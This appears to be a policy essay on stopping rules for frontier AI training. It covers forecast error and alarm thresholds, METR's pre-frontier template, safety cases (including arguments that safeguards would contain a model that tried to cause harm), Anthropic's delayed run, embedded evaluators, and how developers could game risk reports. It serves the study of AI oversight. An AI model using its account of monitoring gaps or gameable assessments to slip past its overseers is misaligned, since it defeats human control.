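A series of passes is also less reassuring when the tests share an error. If brief post-training lowers every checkpoint's score by ten points, passing ten tests is hardly better evidence than passing one.

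The bigger difference from medicine is that a missed crossing matters more than a false alarm. The corrections reduce false alarms by making the alarm harder to trigger, so more crossings are missed. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ceiling is 50, and a safe model scores 40 on average. An alarm at 44.9 flags the safe model 5% of the time and misses a model that has reached the ceiling about 5% of the time. Splitting the 5% false alarm rate equally over ten tests raises the alarm to 47.7 and the chance of missing the model at the ceiling to 22%.

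For a capability ceiling, it is better to keep the sensitive alarm and respond to it first with a deeper test. If the two tests' errors are independent, a safe model will fail both on only 0.25% of test dates, which gives a 2.5% chance of this happening at least once in ten dates. The chance of missing a model at the ceiling is about 9%, because the model has to trigger both alarms to be caught. If the tests share a weakness, such as poor elicitation, the true figure will be higher.

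### Choices the arithmetic leaves open

Each of these probabilities concerns a single ability that somebody has chosen to measure. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of crossing each of ten ceilings has a 40% chance of crossing at least one if the errors are independent. To keep that overall risk from rising as it adds ceilings, the developer has to accept a smaller chance for each. None of these ceilings covers an ability that nobody has chosen to measure, and the best defence there may be a crude limit on general performance that applies whether or not anybody has identified a danger.

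A rule also has to specify what happens to a halted checkpoint. If the alarm goes off at 45 and the ceiling is 50, the developer has a model that is legal to keep but perhaps only a few weeks of training away from a prohibited one. Anybody who steals it can train it past the ceiling. The developer could delete it, lock it away, use it only for safety research, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and train on different data. Deletion is the safest option and the one developers will like least. If the rule requires only a halt, the developer will choose among these options under commercial pressure.

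False alarms set developers back by an amount that no statistical method can estimate for everybody. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

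A developer who delays a run instead of cancelling it can finish it once safeguards have improved and compare the result with the forecast. This is almost the only way to learn how often the rule raises false alarms.

Raw compute is the easiest to verify, because an auditor can count the chips and the hours. It is much harder to verify the factors that determine whether the forecast is accurate, including the post-training recipe, the effort put into elicitation, and the results of small runs that the developer may prefer not to report. In many clinical trials, an independent committee reviews the interim results and advises on whether to stop, while the drug's maker doesn't see them. No AI developer can train a model blind in this way, but outsiders could at least see the results when the developer does.

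### METR's template

The most complete public template for a stopping rule is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks for developers to fill in. It has separate measures for developers well behind the leaders and for those who have caught up.

A developer who is behind the leading AI companies sets ceilings on benchmarks that are cheap to run. Some, such as MMLU and HumanEval, measure general ability, and the developer's models have to score below the best results of early 2024. A general limit like this is crude, but it could catch a danger that nobody listed. Other benchmarks measure skills related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and METR wants these ceilings set well below the scores of human experts. The developer fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the ceilings. It shares the forecasts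 with an outside auditor every three to six months and warns its chief executive if a model looks likely to cross a ceiling soon.

Once a model reaches any of these ceilings, stricter measures apply:

1. The developer tests its current model on dangerous tasks, making the kind of effort a malicious actor with the model's parameters might make. This can include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks.
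2. It fits scaling laws for how performance on those tests changes with more compute or better elicitation.
3. It writes a "pre-scaleup safety case", which argues that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and states how large an increase would be safe.
4. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the case. They can ask for more evidence before they decide.
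5. The developer trains only as far as the approved case allows, then halts.

The developer repeats the assessment whenever a model uses at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, and at least every six months. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must treat the model as having it. It must also reach the required security level before developing a model that crosses the threshold, which partly addresses the problem of a halted checkpoint.

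METR's template has nearly all the parts of a usable rule. It mainly lacks an error range for the forecast and a maximum acceptable probability of crossing the ceiling. METR mentions a safety margin but doesn't give its size, and asks only for "reasonably strong evidence" that a model lacks an ability. Two reviewers could therefore read the same forecast and disagree about whether it was good enough.

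Even with a fixed interval between tests, a developer needs to set a tolerated probability of crossing the ceiling, because the same increase in compute can carry very different risks. In the worked example, if the last tested model used 10^25 FLOP, a fourfold increase has a 3.6% chance of crossing the ceiling. If that model stays below and nothing else about the forecast changes, the next fourfold increase has a 25% chance, about seven times as high. In practice, testing the first model would also improve the forecast for the second, but the developer would still need a tolerated probability to decide whether to go ahead.

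The six-month limit may also need shortening. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, its models would improve about as much in six months as they previously did in a year. METR also warns that the template's stricter measures may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

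### Safety cases and weaker promises

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write them.

OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before further frontier reinforcement learning could work quite differently from a capability ceiling. METR's template requires a safety case before internal use of models that can automate AI research, and mentions three possible arguments that a developer can make. These are that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would contain it if it tried, or that it would not try. Before training, the first argument depends on a forecast like the one in the worked example. The other two would allow a developer to train a model of any ability if reviewers trusted the safeguards or the model's intentions. OpenAI's separate proposal to limit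 pretraining loss is closer to a ceiling, but it would also let developers go past the limit once they can monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic moved away from a firm stopping rule in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the change, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety goals, and approval from senior figures, including the chief executive and the board, for major capability advances.

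Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus without meeting a requirement from its original 2023 policy. Anthropic had already loosened the requirement, and a document linked from its website discussed the change.

OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. Since 2025, it has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026). These exceptions are understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its business without making anybody safer. But if a rule lapses when a rival ignores it, the least careful company determines how much protection the rule provides.

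### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline of legislation that would apply to all leading developers. In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block deployment, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. He now wants that power to cover training as well. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of his five principles:

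1. Developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they approve, would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its release, its internal use or its training, following a clear procedure.
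3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

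The first and fifth principles would make forecasting a legal requirement. A risk assessment at the start of training has to predict what the model will be able to do, and an agency that wants to block a run before the model reaches a threshold has to judge whether that prediction is reliable. Because the agency would set the thresholds, it would also have to supply the missing numbers, most importantly the tolerated probability.

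An earlier draft from Anthropic shows how difficult that could be. Anthropic wanted the government to block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which describes a confidential document obtained by Politico. Because these limits are on harm rather than ability, a forecaster would have to predict a test score, and then somebody would have to predict how many people a model with that score might hurt. The second prediction may well be less accurate.

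The waiting period doesn't depend on a forecast. It gives researchers time to study a finished model before that model helps build a stronger one. This time would be particularly useful if AI-designed training methods are about to make old scaling laws obsolete. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which it will still use the model for safety and security research.

### Anthropic's delayed run

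Anthropic is using the delay before its next pretraining run, now due in January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Small-scale research continues. The company is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning tasks, and has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. If Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress by January, he will delay the run further.

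Anthropic is holding a run before it starts, which is close to the action a stopping rule would require. But it has not published a score or forecast that would determine when the run may begin. Its condition concerns only the safeguards, which it can inspect now.

Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, argues that outsiders can't verify even this much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter points out that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. It does believe Anthropic delayed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

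One way to check compliance is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called these embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models. An evaluator with that access could also confirm when pretraining begins and check whether the small models used for a forecast received proper tuning and elicitation.

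thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This would be a serious problem for a stopping rule, because the training recipe is both a valuable secret and the thing an evaluator most needs to see.

### Objections to a legal rule

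thezvi also worries that companies could game the risk assessments. A developer that wanted to satisfy the letter of the law could write a report that reveals very little, and he doubts that legislators can specify a report that would be hard to game. He cites Anthropic's response to California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law alongside its main policy. He asks who would audit the reports and what would happen if a model failed a test.

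A numerical rule would make it harder for a developer to hide behind vague wording. If the developer registers a forecast of 27% with a stated error range and the model scores 70%, the forecast will look bad. The developer could still choose an easy test or claim an error range too wide to be proved wrong. But if the rule sets a tolerated probability of crossing the ceiling, a wider range would reduce the size of the run the developer could get approved, which would partly offset the temptation to widen it.

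Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that other critics fear rules like Amodei's would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. A stopping rule could favour large companies because they have more past runs from which to calculate forecast errors and can afford bigger ladders of small models, so they would get approval for bigger runs under the same tolerance. An agency could reduce this advantage by publishing pooled forecast records and exempting runs far below the frontier, as METR's lighter measures partly do.

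According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei opposes leaving the matter to the companies because a single one breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules, which would give developers some reason to take more care than the rules require.

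Another common objection is that American limits would let China take the lead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They describe their proposals as tentative. The argument seems right, but it is less reassuring if Chinese developers can make most of the same discoveries themselves.

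Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further than a stopping rule by permanently banning superintelligent AI. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) say Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

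The disagreement is partly about forecasting. If developers can predict dangerous abilities to within a quarter of an order of magnitude of compute, a stopping rule lets training runs grow steadily up to a point known fairly precisely. If the small models all score at chance, or sudden jumps are likely, a rule that tolerates a 1% chance of crossing the ceiling would permit hardly any run larger than the last one tested, so it would work much like a pause. Supporters of a ban would still object that a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster is too high.

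A last objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write such a rule. Any tolerance or error range an agency chose today would rest on a handful of published forecasts. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early rules against this kind of criticism. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it, and thinks that waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggests that critics ask how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

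This is a good defence of starting with a rough rule. It is a weaker defence of Anthropic's recent revisions, because the company removed a commitment to pause instead of making it more precise. A developer following Karnofsky's advice could publish a forecast, an error range and a tolerated probability for its next run, even without promising to act on them. After three or four runs, outsiders could calculate how often the rule would have stopped a safe model and how often it would have let a dangerous one through.
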